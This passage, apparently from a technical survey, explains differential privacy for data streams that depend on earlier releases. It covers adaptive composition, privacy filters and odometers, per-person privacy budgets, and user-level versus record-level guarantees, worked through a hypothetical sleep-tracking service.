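The argument holds only if the other users react only to what is in the transcript. Suppose the service tries an unpublished version on 500 users and then trains on their next records. Those records may differ between the two worlds even if all the published models agree. The operator can fix this by treating the trial version as a release with its own bound. It is harder to handle the case where Ada describes her sleep on the service's forum and ten readers change their habits. Up to eleven records, including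 hers, may then differ between the two worlds for reasons unrelated to any release, and with Gaussian noise ρ could be 121 times as large.

The argument also requires each round's bound to hold for every possible set of other records, not only the set that arrived.

### A string that unlocks the data

A small artificial example shows how badly privacy can fail without such a bound. A system holds a sensitive dataset and publishes a random 40-bit string at the first step. At every later step it outputs 0, unless the incoming record equals the string, in which case it publishes the whole dataset.

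Someone who writes the stream in advance can't know the string, so each record matches it with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, and the chance of any match over 120 steps is at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The system is therefore (0, 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰)-differentially private for oblivious streams. This strong guarantee fails against an adaptive adversary, who copies the string into the next record and receives the dataset with certainty. Bun and colleagues present this example as a simplified form of a 2022 construction by Denisov and colleagues.

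This system does not satisfy Rényi differential privacy even on fixed streams, because any chance of total exposure makes the divergence infinite. In a milder version that can satisfy it, the later inputs are questions, so only Ada's stored yes-or-no answer needs protection. When a question matches the string, the system reports her answer once, truthfully with probability 99.9%. The divergence at order 2 is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ for any 120 questions fixed in advance, but 6.9 for a questioner who copies the string. A Rényi bound proved for fixed streams therefore does not automatically hold when inputs depend on earlier releases. Round-by-round composition gives the right answer here, because it requires a bound for the round in which the question matches, which is 6.9.

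### Guarantees that survive feedback

Pure ε-differential privacy carries over unchanged to data that depend on earlier outputs, a result that Bun and colleagues credit to Denisov and colleagues. Once the adversary's random choices are fixed, a given sequence of outputs determines everything the adversary writes. The probability of that sequence in the game therefore equals the probability that the mechanism produces it on one fixed stream. The left and right versions of this stream are neighbours, so the two probabilities differ by at most a factor of e^ε.

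This reasoning fails for guarantees that allow a δ or bound a Rényi average, because different outputs lead the adversary to different streams. For each output, the adversary can choose the stream on which that output reveals the most. A guarantee for any one fixed stream averages these revealing cases with many harmless ones.

This distinction matters for methods that researchers still analyse on fixed streams. *A Simple Black-Box Framework for Differentially Private Continual Release on Data Streams* (Gogate, Tomashevsky and Zhou, 2026) makes an ordinary streaming algorithm private by publishing only when its estimate passes certain thresholds. If the underlying algorithm is deterministic and always accurate, the guarantee is pure, so it also holds under feedback. If the algorithm is randomised, δ includes the chance that the algorithm is inaccurate on a stream fixed in advance. An operator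 would need a separate proof that users' reactions cannot raise that chance.

There are separate proofs of adaptive privacy for Gaussian noise. For the tree of noisy block totals, Jain and colleagues use a simulator that replaces the mechanism but has no access to the hidden bit. For each block without the challenge record, the simulator adds up the records and draws the noise itself. For each block that contains it, the simulator gets a noisy copy of the challenge record from a separate Gaussian mechanism that has access to the bit, then adds the block's other records. The adversary's view is exactly the same as in the real game.

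The adversary can therefore learn about the bit only from the noisy copies. The earlier tree with eight updates has at most four copies, which together give ρ = 1/2, the same as for fixed streams. Denisov and colleagues proved the corresponding result for Gaussian matrix mechanisms in general.

### What feedback can cost in accuracy

Even where a guarantee still holds, a task may become harder. Jain and colleagues left open whether any problem is much harder to solve privately on adaptive streams than on oblivious ones, and Bun and colleagues constructed such a problem.

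In their problem, d people each contribute a private bit, +1 or −1. More people then arrive, each with a list of d signs, and after every arrival the algorithm must publish its own list of d signs. The published list must agree with the private bits more often than chance by a small fixed margin. Apart from the correlation that this agreement explains, it must be almost uncorrelated with every list received so far.

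Randomised response solves the problem on an oblivious stream. The algorithm reports each private bit correctly with, say, 55% probability and publishes the same list forever, which gives ε = 0.2 in total. Because the incoming lists don't depend on the published one, accidental correlations between them stay small for a number of steps that grows exponentially with d.

An adaptive adversary submits the algorithm's last answer as the next incoming list. The algorithm can't repeat an answer it has already received as a list, so it must compute a new one that is nearly unrelated to all its previous answers except through the private bits. Each new answer reveals more about those bits. After about 10,000 answers at this margin, a majority vote at each position recovers at least 89% of the private bits, so no algorithm with ε = 1/5 and δ = 1/20 can stay accurate for that long with 99% probability.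 This number of steps doesn't grow with d.

The oblivious algorithm remains private in this attack because it satisfies pure differential privacy, but it starts giving wrong answers. The separation is therefore about how long a private algorithm can stay accurate, and does not show that feedback increases the privacy loss of any given mechanism.

The problem is also artificial, and Bun and colleagues ask whether a "more natural" example exists. Feedback makes little difference on one natural task, studied by Jain and colleagues, in which a health agency tracks many medical conditions and reports, after each new patient, the number of cases of the most common one. Continual reporting can require an error about T^(1/3) times that of a single report, even on oblivious streams. Jain and colleagues' mechanisms also achieve this error on adaptive streams, up to logarithmic factors.

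### Certifying a mechanism for adaptive use

Chan and colleagues give conditions under which an existing privacy proof for fixed streams also covers adaptive streams. The two main conditions are that each round draws random numbers independent of those in every other round, and that the privacy loss from a changed record in any round does not depend on the records that both worlds share. If a mechanism meets these conditions and is (ε, δ)-differentially private for fixed streams of every finite length, their theorem gives the same ε and δ for adaptive streams. As in the game above, the two streams may differ at only one position.

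Every record after the challenge round is the same in both worlds. These shared records may change what the mechanism releases, but by assumption they do not change how much the release reveals about the challenge. The privacy loss in each round therefore has the same distribution whatever records the adversary chooses, and with fresh noise the total has the same distribution as on a fixed stream. Running sums with Gaussian noise satisfy this assumption because a difference of 1 is equally hard to detect whether the other records add up to 3 or to 3,000.

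An earlier version of the paper required only fresh randomness. The revised version adds the condition on shared records and gives a counterexample showing why it is necessary. In the counterexample, Ada contributes a bit b, and the system releases a first output. Someone then supplies a second bit q, which is the same in both worlds, and the system releases a second output with fresh randomness.

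| Probability that the output is 1 | b = 0 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Second output, if q = 0 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Second output, if q = 1 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

If q is fixed in advance, the system is (0, 0.09)-differentially private. An adversary who sets q equal to the first output can tell the two values of b apart with an advantage of 0.0991, which exceeds the permitted 0.09. The choice of q determines whether a second output of 1 is evidence for b = 0 or b = 1, so the adversary can choose the more useful option after seeing the first output.

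The damage is modest compared with the random string, and an operator who adds up the worst-case δ of each round avoids it. The first output has a δ of at most 0.03 and the second at most 0.09, and their sum of 0.12 holds whether q is fixed or adaptive. The error arises only when someone computes a tighter joint δ for fixed streams and applies it to adaptive ones.

A mechanism that fails the checklist may still be safe. Chan and colleagues say that optimisers with momentum or adaptive step sizes need a separate audit. Their own randomised buffering, a method for hiding whether someone took part at all, also needed one.

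### Several systems that use the same people's data

Ada may also use a fitness tracker and a pharmacy app that each release models trained on their users' data. Someone who reads the tracker's latest output may change what they enter in the sleep service, then ask the pharmacy app a question based on the result. Earlier theorems on interleaved questions assumed that every system's dataset was fixed from the start.

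Henzinger, Safavi and Vadhan (2024), in *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms*, removed that assumption. In their game, an adversary sends messages to the systems in any order, and each message may be a new record or a question. The adversary sends every message as a pair, and a single hidden bit determines which half the systems receive. A checker stops the game if the pairs sent to any one system no longer describe neighbouring inputs. The checker's rule determines whether the guarantee protects a single record or all the records of one user.

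They prove that the systems compose as well as separate, one-time releases do, including under Rényi bounds. If the three services have ρ values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 against adaptive streams, the total is 0.08, or ε = 2.2 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Only someone who knows all three bounds can calculate this total.

A different rule applies if each person's data go to only one of many systems. Ada's privacy loss then comes only from the system that holds her record, provided that either every system receives its complete dataset before it releases anything or every system satisfies pure differential privacy. Henzinger and colleagues show that this rule can fail when records keep arriving and the guarantees have a δ.

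Their example is a system that outputs, after its first input, whether it is broken. It is broken with probability δ, and a broken system publishes its next input. Each system alone is (0, δ)-differentially private. But an adversary can start many such systems with harmless inputs, wait until one reports that it is broken, and send Ada's record there. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the chance of success is about 0.1% with 1,000 systems and 63% with a million. They constructed an analogous counterexample for Rényi bounds.

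The earlier plan, in which each monthly draw reads only that month's 1,000 new records, does not have this problem. Each month's mechanism receives all its records before releasing its single draw, so the adversary cannot tell in advance which month's draw will be revealing. Ada's privacy loss still comes from one draw, with ρ = 0.002.

Henzinger and colleagues also give conditions under which a large system built from smaller private ones is itself private. The large system may use raw records only as inputs to its private parts. What it publishes, and when it starts or queries a part, must depend only on outputs that are already private. A service that retrains early because the raw number of complaints has jumped violates this condition, because the release date then depends directly on private records. The bound on the model does not cover that date.

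### Posterior draws under feedback

A Bayesian model usually treats records as independent given its parameters. Feedback makes this assumption false, because users who follow the same advice change their sleep in similar ways. The resulting estimate may be poor, but the privacy bound still holds, because it compares the posteriors that the same formula produces from two datasets and does not require the model to describe how the data arose.

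The draw of average sleep behaves like ordinary Gaussian noise. With ω again standing for n plus the number of records that the prior is worth, Zhou and Liu's calculation shows that replacing Ada's report y with y′ costs

ρ = (y − y′)² / (2σ²ω).

This formula doesn't include anyone else's report. If n follows a schedule fixed in advance and each draw uses fresh random numbers, the draws meet both of Chan and colleagues' conditions.

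Feedback can still affect the privacy loss through n, the number of records. The ten-year total of ε = 0.78 assumed that 1,000 new records would arrive every month. If the first model is so bad that nobody else joins, every later draw uses the same 1,000 records and the total reaches 3.88. To keep 0.78 valid whatever users do, the service can skip any month in which it has fewer records than planned. Under the replace-one convention, skipping reveals nothing about Ada's report, because both datasets have the same size. Calculating the privacy loss from the number of records that actually arrived requires the rules for adaptive budgets in the next section.

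In linear regression, the scale of the noise depends on other people's characteristics, and so does the cost of Ada's record. Suppose a model with a single coefficient estimates how a drug changes hours of sleep. Let the noise and the prior both have a standard deviation of four hours, and let any two outcomes differ by at most eight hours. If m users take the drug, including Ada, then replacing her outcome costs at most

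ρ = 2/(m + 1).

With 99 such users, the privacy loss is 0.02. Suppose the March model's output suggests that the drug ruins sleep, and the other 98 stop taking it. Ada's next outcome is then the only one that bears on the drug's effect, and its privacy loss rises to 1. Each draw still uses fresh randomness, but the privacy loss from the same change now depends on the shared records, so the certification theorem does not apply.

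Composition still works if the operator uses a bound that holds for every dataset. When only the outcome changes, Zhou and Liu's bound gives ρ = 2 here, twice the largest possible privacy loss, because it leaves out the precision that Ada's own record contributes. Over twelve monthly releases, ρ totals 24 and ε is 60. If all 99 users were certain to stay, the total would be 0.24 and ε would be 3.88. A stronger prior can close this gap. Reducing its standard deviation to 0.4 hours makes it worth 100 records and lowers the bound to ρ = 0.02 per release, however the other users react. But this prior also biases the estimate, halving the estimated effect even with 99 users on the drug.

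Adding or removing a whole record is harder to handle. The noise scale then differs between the two datasets, and Zhou and Liu's bound assumes that every outcome lies within a fixed distance of the model's fitted value. The service can limit each report to a fixed range, but this alone does not limit the distance. If many people on a low dose report large effects, the model may predict an effect for Ada's high dose that is far larger than any she could report. The operator would have to rule out such a fit for every dataset that users' reactions might produce.

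Yes-or-no data show the same dependence. Under a uniform prior, a draw can reveal far more about Ada when all users give the same answer, and popular advice could push them towards agreement. Logistic regression with a normal prior is safer in this respect because its bound holds for every dataset. If only Ada's yes-or-no outcome changes, and not her characteristics, Zhou and Liu reduce that bound to a quarter of its value, ρ = R²s²/2.

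All these bounds assume exact draws. Feedback makes an approximate sampler harder to validate, because users' reactions to new models may produce data unlike any the operator has tested the sampler on.

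## Budgets chosen during deployment and totals kept for each person

The composition theorem adds up privacy budgets that the operator fixed before the first release. In a live service, the operator usually decides how much noise to add to April's model, or whether to publish one, after seeing how March's model performed. Both the budgets and the number of releases then depend on earlier releases. Privacy filters and odometers extend the accounting to this case, and one version of the filter keeps a separate total for each user.

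### Why a fixed plan cannot serve as a live meter

*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) describes an analyst who keeps asking noisy counting questions until one answer exceeds a threshold. No finite ε covers this procedure in advance, because it might run for a very long time. If it stops after k questions, a composition theorem that requires k to be fixed in advance does not apply, because k depended on the answers.

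Choosing budgets during deployment works for the simplest rule, which adds the ε values of pure differential privacy. The loss in each round can't exceed that round's ε, so the total can't exceed the sum. It fails for advanced composition and for an ε computed from a Rényi total. Those bounds limit to δ the probability that the loss exceeds ε at one moment chosen in advance. Someone who can stop at any moment has many chances to stop when the loss is unusually high. A researcher who tests after every new observation and stops at the first significant result finds too many false effects for the same reason.

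Rogers and colleagues define two tools, privacy filters and privacy odometers. A privacy filter enforces a preset limit (ε, δ). Before each release, it uses the privacy parameters of the past releases and the proposed one to return "continue" or "halt". The filter is valid if the probability that the privacy loss exceeds ε before it halts is at most δ, however the operator chooses the parameters. A privacy odometer has no preset limit and computes a reading after each release from the parameters used so far. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is no higher than the reading, whenever the operator stops.

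Rogers and colleagues proved that an odometer's bound has to be looser than a filter's. Their adversary uses randomised response with the same small ε in every round and stops as soon as the loss is unusually large for the number of rounds played. Over k rounds, a filter can achieve a bound of order ε√(k log(1/δ)), but any odometer needs one of order ε√(k log(log(n)/δ)), where n is the number of records. The gap is small when δ is much smaller than 1/n, as it normally should be. With 1,000 records and δ = 10⁻⁶, for example, the extra logarithm raises the square root by only 7%.

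### Stopping before a Rényi limit

The filter of Feldman and Zrnic uses a fixed order α and a limit B. Before round t, the operator computes τₜ, the Rényi bound of the proposed mechanism given the transcript so far. The operator runs the mechanism only if τ₁ + … + τₜ is at most B. Otherwise, the operator can add more noise and try again, or stop.

In the earlier proof of composition, each round's bound was a constant and could move outside the average. Now it varies with the transcript, so Feldman and Zrnic discount the likelihood ratio by the costs as they arise:

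Mₜ = ( P(a₁, …, aₜ)/Q(a₁, …, aₜ) )^α · e^(−(α−1)(τ₁ + … + τₜ)), with outputs drawn from Q.

Given any transcript up to round t − 1, the new factor in the likelihood ratio, raised to the power α, averages at most e^((α−1)τₜ). The new discount cancels this bound, so the expected value of Mₜ is at most Mₜ₋₁. Since M starts at 1, its average never rises above 1, and by the optional stopping theorem this also holds at stopping times that depend on the transcript. The τₜ never add up to more than B, so the discount factor is never below e^(−(α−1)B). The average of the likelihood ratio to the power α is then at most e^((α−1)B), so the divergence is at most B.

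A plan fixed in advance with total B has the same privacy bound, so choosing each release's budget during deployment doesn't weaken the bound. Suppose each release satisfies pure differential privacy with ε = 0.01, and the limit is ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Adding the ε values allows 100 releases, and the original filter of Rogers and colleagues allows 147. The Rényi filter allows 349, as many as a fixed plan under the same conversion.

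For zCDP, the operator adds the values of ρ, and a single limit covers every Rényi order. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2023) extends this to mechanisms that have a small probability δₜ of unlimited privacy loss. The operator adds up the ρₜ and the δₜ separately and stops before either total passes its limit.

For a general Rényi curve, *Practical Privacy Filters and Odometers with Rényi Differential Privacy* (Lécuyer, 2021) lets releases continue as long as at least one order is within its limit. The proof applies the one-order filter theorem to such an order, but the theorem requires the same order for all transcripts, and the order chosen here may differ between them. Dividing δ by the number of orders when setting the limits fixes the proof.

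### Six months with a limit

Suppose the sleep service publishes draws from the posterior of average sleep, based on the same 1,000 records each month. With the earlier assumptions (reports between 4 and 12 hours, σ of 4 hours and a flat prior), one draw has ρ = 0.002. Publishing the average of m draws instead multiplies ρ by m, and publishing a draw with c times the variance divides ρ by c. The operator sets a limit of ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁶, which allows a total ρ of 0.0174.

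| Month | Proposal | Cost ρ | Total ρ if released | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | One draw | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | Continue |
| February | Average of four draws | 0.0080 | 0.0100 | Continue |
| March | One draw | 0.0020 | 0.0120 | Continue |
| April | One draw, twice the variance | 0.0010 | 0.0130 | Continue |
| May | Average of four draws | 0.0080 | 0.0210 | Halt |
| May, revised | Average of two draws | 0.0040 | 0.0170 | Continue |
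| June | One draw | 0.0020 | 0.0190 | Halt |
| June, revised | One draw, five times the variance | 0.0004 | 0.0174 | Continue |

The operator might take the extra draws in February because January's result was surprising. Under a fixed plan, an operator who wanted the option of four draws in any month would have to budget 0.008 for every month and could publish only twice. As when choosing release dates, the operator must base each proposal on published outputs and not on the raw records.

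The filter also lets the operator use the number of records that actually arrived, if that number is public. The ten-year plan with 1,000 new records a month needed a total ρ of just under 0.0108. Under that limit, releases can continue for ten years if records arrive on schedule. If nobody joins after the first month, the filter stops releases after the fifth draw.

Lécuyer tested a filter while training an image classifier with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Every ten epochs (passes over the data), the program made a noisy count of correctly classified training images and added the privacy loss from this count to the total. If the count had clearly improved, the program added more noise to later steps. Otherwise it reduced the noise again, though never below its original level. The saved budget allowed up to three times as many epochs. Average accuracy over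 five runs rose from 54.6% to 57.2% under the same privacy limit.

### A reading at any time

Suppose the operator stops in April after using ρ = 0.013. A fixed plan with that total would have ε = 0.86, but with a filter the operator can report only the limit set in January, ε = 1. The operator would need an odometer to report a smaller ε.

Lécuyer builds one from a series of filters whose limits double. The reading comes from the smallest filter that would not yet have halted. Nobody knows in advance which filter this will be, so the f-th filter gets a share δ/(2f²) of the permitted failure probability, and the shares add up to less than δ. If B_f is the limit of the f-th filter, the reading at order α is

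B_f + log(2f²/δ)/(α − 1).

Tracking several orders at once divides δ further, by the number of orders.

Whitehouse and colleagues avoid the grid with bounds that hold for a random process at all times at once. Their "filter odometer" is equivalent to fixing one Rényi order in advance and reading αρ + log(1/δ)/(α − 1). As ρ grows, this is a straight line that touches the fixed-plan curve at one point. Their "mixture odometer" combines many orders. Its reading is

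V/2 + √( 2(V + γ) · log( √((V + γ)/γ) / δ ) ),

where the operator chooses γ in advance and V is the sum of the squared ε values. They prove this for mechanisms whose loss in each round has a fixed maximum, but the same argument covers the normally distributed losses of these draws, with V = 2ρ. A third version, the "stitched odometer", grows most slowly in the long run but gives no reading until V passes a chosen minimum.

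The next table applies these methods to the six releases. The filter odometer uses order 29, and the mixture odometer uses γ = 0.001. Lécuyer's odometer uses twenty orders, each double the one before, which is the suggested range for 1,000 records.

| After | Fixed plan | Filter odometer | Mixture odometer | Lécuyer's odometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| February | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
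| March | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 1.13 |
| April | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 1.13 |
| May | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| June | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.13 |

Order 29 suits a total near 0.0174, so the filter odometer is nearly as low as the fixed plan from February on. The filter odometer would become loose again at much larger totals. The mixture odometer stays 8% to 15% above the fixed plan throughout. Lécuyer's odometer rises in large steps because its limits double. No odometer is best everywhere, because a bound that is tight early has to be looser later.

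Whitehouse and colleagues consider Lécuyer's guarantee not comparable with theirs because it is not stated as a bound that holds at all times simultaneously. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because Lécuyer's theorem covers every adversary, including one who stops as soon as the privacy loss exceeds the odometer's reading, and this implies such a bound.

Even a coarse odometer can give a much lower ε when training ends early. Lécuyer planned to adapt a pretrained image classifier to CIFAR-10 over 50 epochs, for which ordinary accounting gives ε = 5.76. Accuracy levelled off after about 20 epochs, when the odometer read 4.7. Training reached 80% accuracy in six epochs, at a reading of 3.24. A run that began with more noise and reduced it only when progress stalled took up to eight epochs to reach 80%, at a reading of 1.45.

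### What a reading promises

An odometer's reading is a guarantee made after the fact, also called ex-post privacy, whereas a filter's limit is guaranteed in advance. Räisä, Koskela and Honkela (2026), in *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity*, illustrate the difference with a mechanism that publishes the whole dataset with probability one half and otherwise publishes nothing. If it publishes nothing, a reading of zero is correct for that run, but no finite ε could have been guaranteed beforehand without a δ of at least one half. According to Lécuyer's theorem, the odometer also makes the whole interaction (ε, δ)-differentially private. Räisä and colleagues point out that this is false if it means a guarantee given in advance.

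They study an after-the-fact version of RDP. The mechanism publishes its own bound τ̂ along with its output, and τ̂ may vary from run to run. The condition is

E[ e^(−(α−1)τ̂) · (P/Q)^α ] ≤ 1, with the output and τ̂ drawn from Q.

The quantity inside the average is M from the filter proof, with τ̂ as the sum of the costs. The running Rényi total at a fixed order is therefore a valid after-the-fact bound, without a grid or rounding up. If τ̂ can never exceed a cap, the mechanism also satisfies ordinary RDP with that cap. An operator can promise users a limit in advance and report the lower running total if the service stops early.

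Räisä and colleagues also asked whether after-the-fact guarantees survive post-processing. Odometers usually promise that the loss exceeds the reading with probability at most δ, and this form does not survive. For example, let a mechanism have three possible outputs:

| Output | Probability with Ada's record | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.79 | 0.90 |

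With a reading of ε = log 2, only output A breaks the bound, so δ = 0.01 is enough. If someone reports A and B as a single output, that output has probability 0.21 with Ada's record and 0.10 without it. The ratio is 2.1, slightly above 2, so the loss now exceeds the reading in 21% of runs. Merging outputs gives an observer no new information, which suggests that the fault is in the definition. The Rényi version still holds after any post-processing, and so does the pure version with δ = 0. It is still unknown whether any after-the-fact version of the usual (ε, δ) inequality does too.

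The Rényi version also covers an operator who keeps improving a release until it is accurate enough. If one noisy estimate of average sleep is too rough, the operator can publish a second and average the two, and the total privacy loss is only that of the average. Räisä and colleagues show that the Brownian mechanism, which publishes a value with less and less noise, is equivalent to this averaging. An accuracy test that uses private records needs its own noise. If those records are separate from the training records, the total privacy loss is the larger of the test's loss and the release's loss, instead of their sum, because each person's record affects only one of them.

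### A separate total for each person

The totals so far are based on the worst record anyone could have. Feldman and Zrnic instead compute Ada's privacy loss from her own record, as the largest Rényi divergence between the outputs with and without it, over all the records other people might have. Before each release, the software computes this loss for every user and leaves out anyone whose total would exceed the limit B. The whole series then satisfies (α, B)-RDP, however long it continues.

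The proof works because each person's total depends only on that person's record and the transcript. Given the same transcript, Ada's presence does not change who else is left out. The datasets used in any round therefore differ at most in her record, and they are identical once she is left out.

In the estimate of average sleep, the software can treat an absent person as someone who reported 8 hours, the middle of the range. This keeps the number of records, and so the width of the posterior, unchanged. By the earlier formula for replacing one report with another, a draw based on 1,000 records costs a user who reports y hours

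ρ = (y − 8)²/32,000.

The table shows how long each user can take part under a limit of ρ = 0.005, or ε = 0.53 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Reported sleep | Cost ρ per draw | Draws before the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 12 hours | 0.0005 | 10 |
| 6 or 10 hours | 0.000125 | 40 |
| 7 or 9 hours | 0.00003125 | 160 |
| 8 hours | 0 | No limit |

If the operator assumed the worst-case privacy loss for everyone, the whole service would have to stop after ten draws. The limit here covers replacing a report with the default of 8 hours. Under the replace-one convention, which also covers swapping a report of 4 hours for one of 12, the bound can be four times as large.

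The reduction can be larger for counts of uncommon events. If the service publishes a noisy count each morning of users who had insomnia the night before, a user's record affects the count only after nights when that user had insomnia. Someone who has insomnia 12 nights a year therefore accumulates privacy loss from 12 releases instead of 365.

Individual accounting helps less when a record's influence depends on other people's data. In the earlier drug regression, the privacy loss from replacing Ada's outcome was only ρ = 0.02 when 98 other people took the same drug. But the individual filter must use the worst case over other people's records, in which Ada is the only person taking the drug and the loss is ρ = 1.

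Using the divergence for the actual dataset would give smaller totals, but those totals are unsuitable for deciding whom to leave out. Ada's record would affect other people's totals and, through them, who remains in the dataset, so her data could keep influencing releases after the software had dropped her.

### Savings in training

Standard accounting for noisy gradient descent assumes that every record's gradient has the maximum permitted length, C, at every step. Feldman and Zrnic instead add up the squared lengths of each record's actual gradients. When standard accounting would require training to stop, many records still have budget left, so training can continue on those.

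The tests used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with δ = 10⁻⁵. The table gives average test accuracy over ten runs, first with C tuned for ordinary training and then with C set 1.5 to 2 times too high.

| ε | Tuned C, ordinary | Tuned C, individual | High C, ordinary | High C, individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 93.29% | 93.64% | 84.47% | 92.25% |
| 0.5 | 94.62% | 94.90% | 92.07% | 94.30% |
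| 1.0 | 96.25% | 96.25% | 94.45% | 95.33% |

With careful tuning, the gain is at most 0.35 percentage points. The gain is much larger when C is set too high, because most gradients are then far shorter than the maximum. This matters for a live service, which may not be able to try many settings. The experiments decided when to stop training using the exact training accuracy, which is not private. Feldman and Zrnic estimate that making this decision privately would use less than 1% of the intended privacy budget. The experiments also used all records at every step. With random batches, individual accounting would still have to compute every record's gradient, which removes the computational advantage of small batches.

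In *Gradients Look Alike*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023) measured how much standard accounting for DP-SGD overstates the privacy loss of particular records. They compared training on a given dataset with training on the same dataset with one record added or removed. Their theorem uses an average over the intermediate models that training tends to reach, rather than assuming the most revealing one at every step, but it requires bounding each step at a higher Rényi order. They estimated this average by repeating the training several times.

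On MNIST and CIFAR-10, many records had a much smaller ε than the worst-case bound, some by more than a factor of ten. Correctly classified images tended to have smaller privacy losses than misclassified ones. Thudi and colleagues argue that these smaller values explain why attacks fail on many records even when the worst-case ε is large. But each result holds only for one record in one dataset, and new records from other users could change it, so it cannot replace the guarantee that a service gives to everyone.

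### Who may see the totals, and who drops out

An individual total is private information. If Ada's total is 0.0005 after the first draw, anyone who sees it knows that she reported either 4 or 12 hours. The software needs the totals to run the filter, but the operator cannot publish them or show them to staff who aren't allowed to see the records. Ada can see her own total, as Feldman and Zrnic note, because it depends only on her record and on releases that are already public. She should not see a total computed on the actual dataset, as in the analysis by Thudi and colleagues, because it could reveal something about other users.

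The operator also needs to know how many people remain in the dataset, but the exact number is private too. A noisy count can estimate it with modest privacy loss, since each person drops out only once.

Dropping people changes what the model estimates. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 users report 4 hours of sleep and nobody reports 12. After ten draws, the software replaces those 50 reports with the default of 8 hours. This raises the average by 0.2 hours, which is more than the standard deviation of the noise in a single draw, 0.13 hours. In the MNIST experiments with tuned settings, the images that used up their budgets first were mostly hard to classify. A service that trains this way for months would gradually stop learning from its most unusual users, who may already get the least suitable advice.

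## Records, users and participation: whose loss the total describes

After ten years of monthly releases from a growing archive, the total for one record was ε = 0.78. If Ada adds a new record every month, the same releases have a total ε of about 43 for all her records. Both totals are correct, but they use different units of privacy. Neighbouring datasets differ in one record for the first total and in all of one user's records for the second.

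### One record or all of a user's records

Suppose 1,000 users each add one report of their sleep every month, and the service keeps them all. In month t it publishes one posterior draw of average sleep, based on 1,000t reports. Under the assumptions of the earlier ten-year example (reports between 4 and 12 hours, σ of 4 hours and a flat prior), the privacy loss for replacing one report is ρ = 0.002/t.

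By month t, Ada has entered t reports. Changing each of them by up to 8 hours can move the posterior mean by at most 8t/(1,000t) = 0.008 hours, whatever the month. The variance of the draw is 16/(1,000t), so the cost is

ρ = 0.008² / (2 · 16/(1,000t)) = 0.002t.

Ada's share of the archive stays at one in a thousand while the draws become more precise. Her reports can shift the first draw by 6% of its standard deviation, and the 120th by 69%. The monthly privacy losses add up to 0.002 · (1 + 2 + … + T), which is 0.156 after 12 months and 14.52 after 120. At δ = 10⁻⁶, these totals convert to ε = 3.1 and ε = 43.

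The table compares this plan with two others. One gives each report a weight of 1/t, so a user's reports together count as one. The other uses only the month's new reports.

| Reports behind each draw | ε for one report, 12 months | ε for one report, 120 months | ε for one user, 12 months | ε for one user, 120 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All so far | 0.59 | 0.78 | 3.1 | 43 |
| All so far, weighted by 1/t | 0.42 | 0.43 | 1.18 | 3.88 |
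| Only the month's new ones | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.18 | 3.88 |

The choice of plan changes the ten-year ε for one report from 0.78 to 0.33, and it determines whether a user has any useful guarantee. As in the earlier example, using each report once does not reduce the accuracy of the ten-year average.

An operator who has only a record-level bound can extend it to k records by group privacy, which treats the change as k successive changes of one record. Bun and Steinke proved that ρ then becomes k²ρ. For an (ε, δ) guarantee, Chan and colleagues give the rule

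(kε, δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))).

Both rules are valid but give loose bounds here. Multiplying the ten-year record-level ρ by 120² gives ε = 247, because it treats Ada's 120 reports as if she had entered them all in the first month. The (ε, δ) rule turns the one-year guarantee into ε = 7.1 with δ = 0.0015, which is larger than one over the number of users. After ten years, its δ exceeds 1. Calculating the effect of a whole user directly, as above, is much better.

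### Capping contributions

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, recommends limiting how many examples each user contributes. The operator can select at most b examples per user before training. With b = 1, protecting a user is the same as protecting an example. With a larger b, the operator can apply group privacy or choose an algorithm that limits each user's influence directly. One such algorithm averages the gradients of a user's examples and treats the result as a single example.

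A cap on stored records doesn't limit how often the service reads them. If the sleep service keeps only each user's first twelve reports but draws from that archive every month, each draw after the first year still adds ρ = 0.024, and the ten-year ε is 15. The service could instead use only new reports and let each user take part in 12 of the 120 months. But with 1,000 users in rotation, each draw uses only 100 reports and adds ten times as much ρ, so the ten-year ε is still 3.88. Capping participation lowers ε only if other users fill the gaps. With 10,000 users in rotation, each draw again uses 1,000 reports and ε falls to 1.18.

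With text, the unit protected can be smaller than anything a user would recognise as a record. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) notes that the language model VaultGemma was pre-trained with protection for sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words).

### When separate batches cost only the maximum

The third plan has the same record-level ε after one year as after ten because each report affects only one draw. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-Plastic Subspace Construction for Differentially Private Continual LoRA*, prove the general rule for a model that learns a sequence of tasks. For each task, they use DP-SGD to train a small set of add-on weights (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA) and merge it into a pretrained image model. If task t is (εₜ, δₜ)-differentially private whatever the earlier tasks released, the whole sequence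 has the largest εₜ and the largest δₜ, not the sums.

The proof follows one record through the sequence of tasks. Suppose Ada's record belongs to task 7. Tasks 1 to 6 read the same data with or without her record, so the distribution of their outputs doesn't change. Task 7 incurs its own privacy loss. Later tasks read the released outputs and data that is the same with or without her record, so they are post-processing with respect to that record.

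This requires a public division of the records into tasks, fixed in advance, with each record in exactly one task. If the service is also meant to hide whether Ada joined in March or April, the neighbouring datasets differ in two batches, and the privacy losses from both add up.

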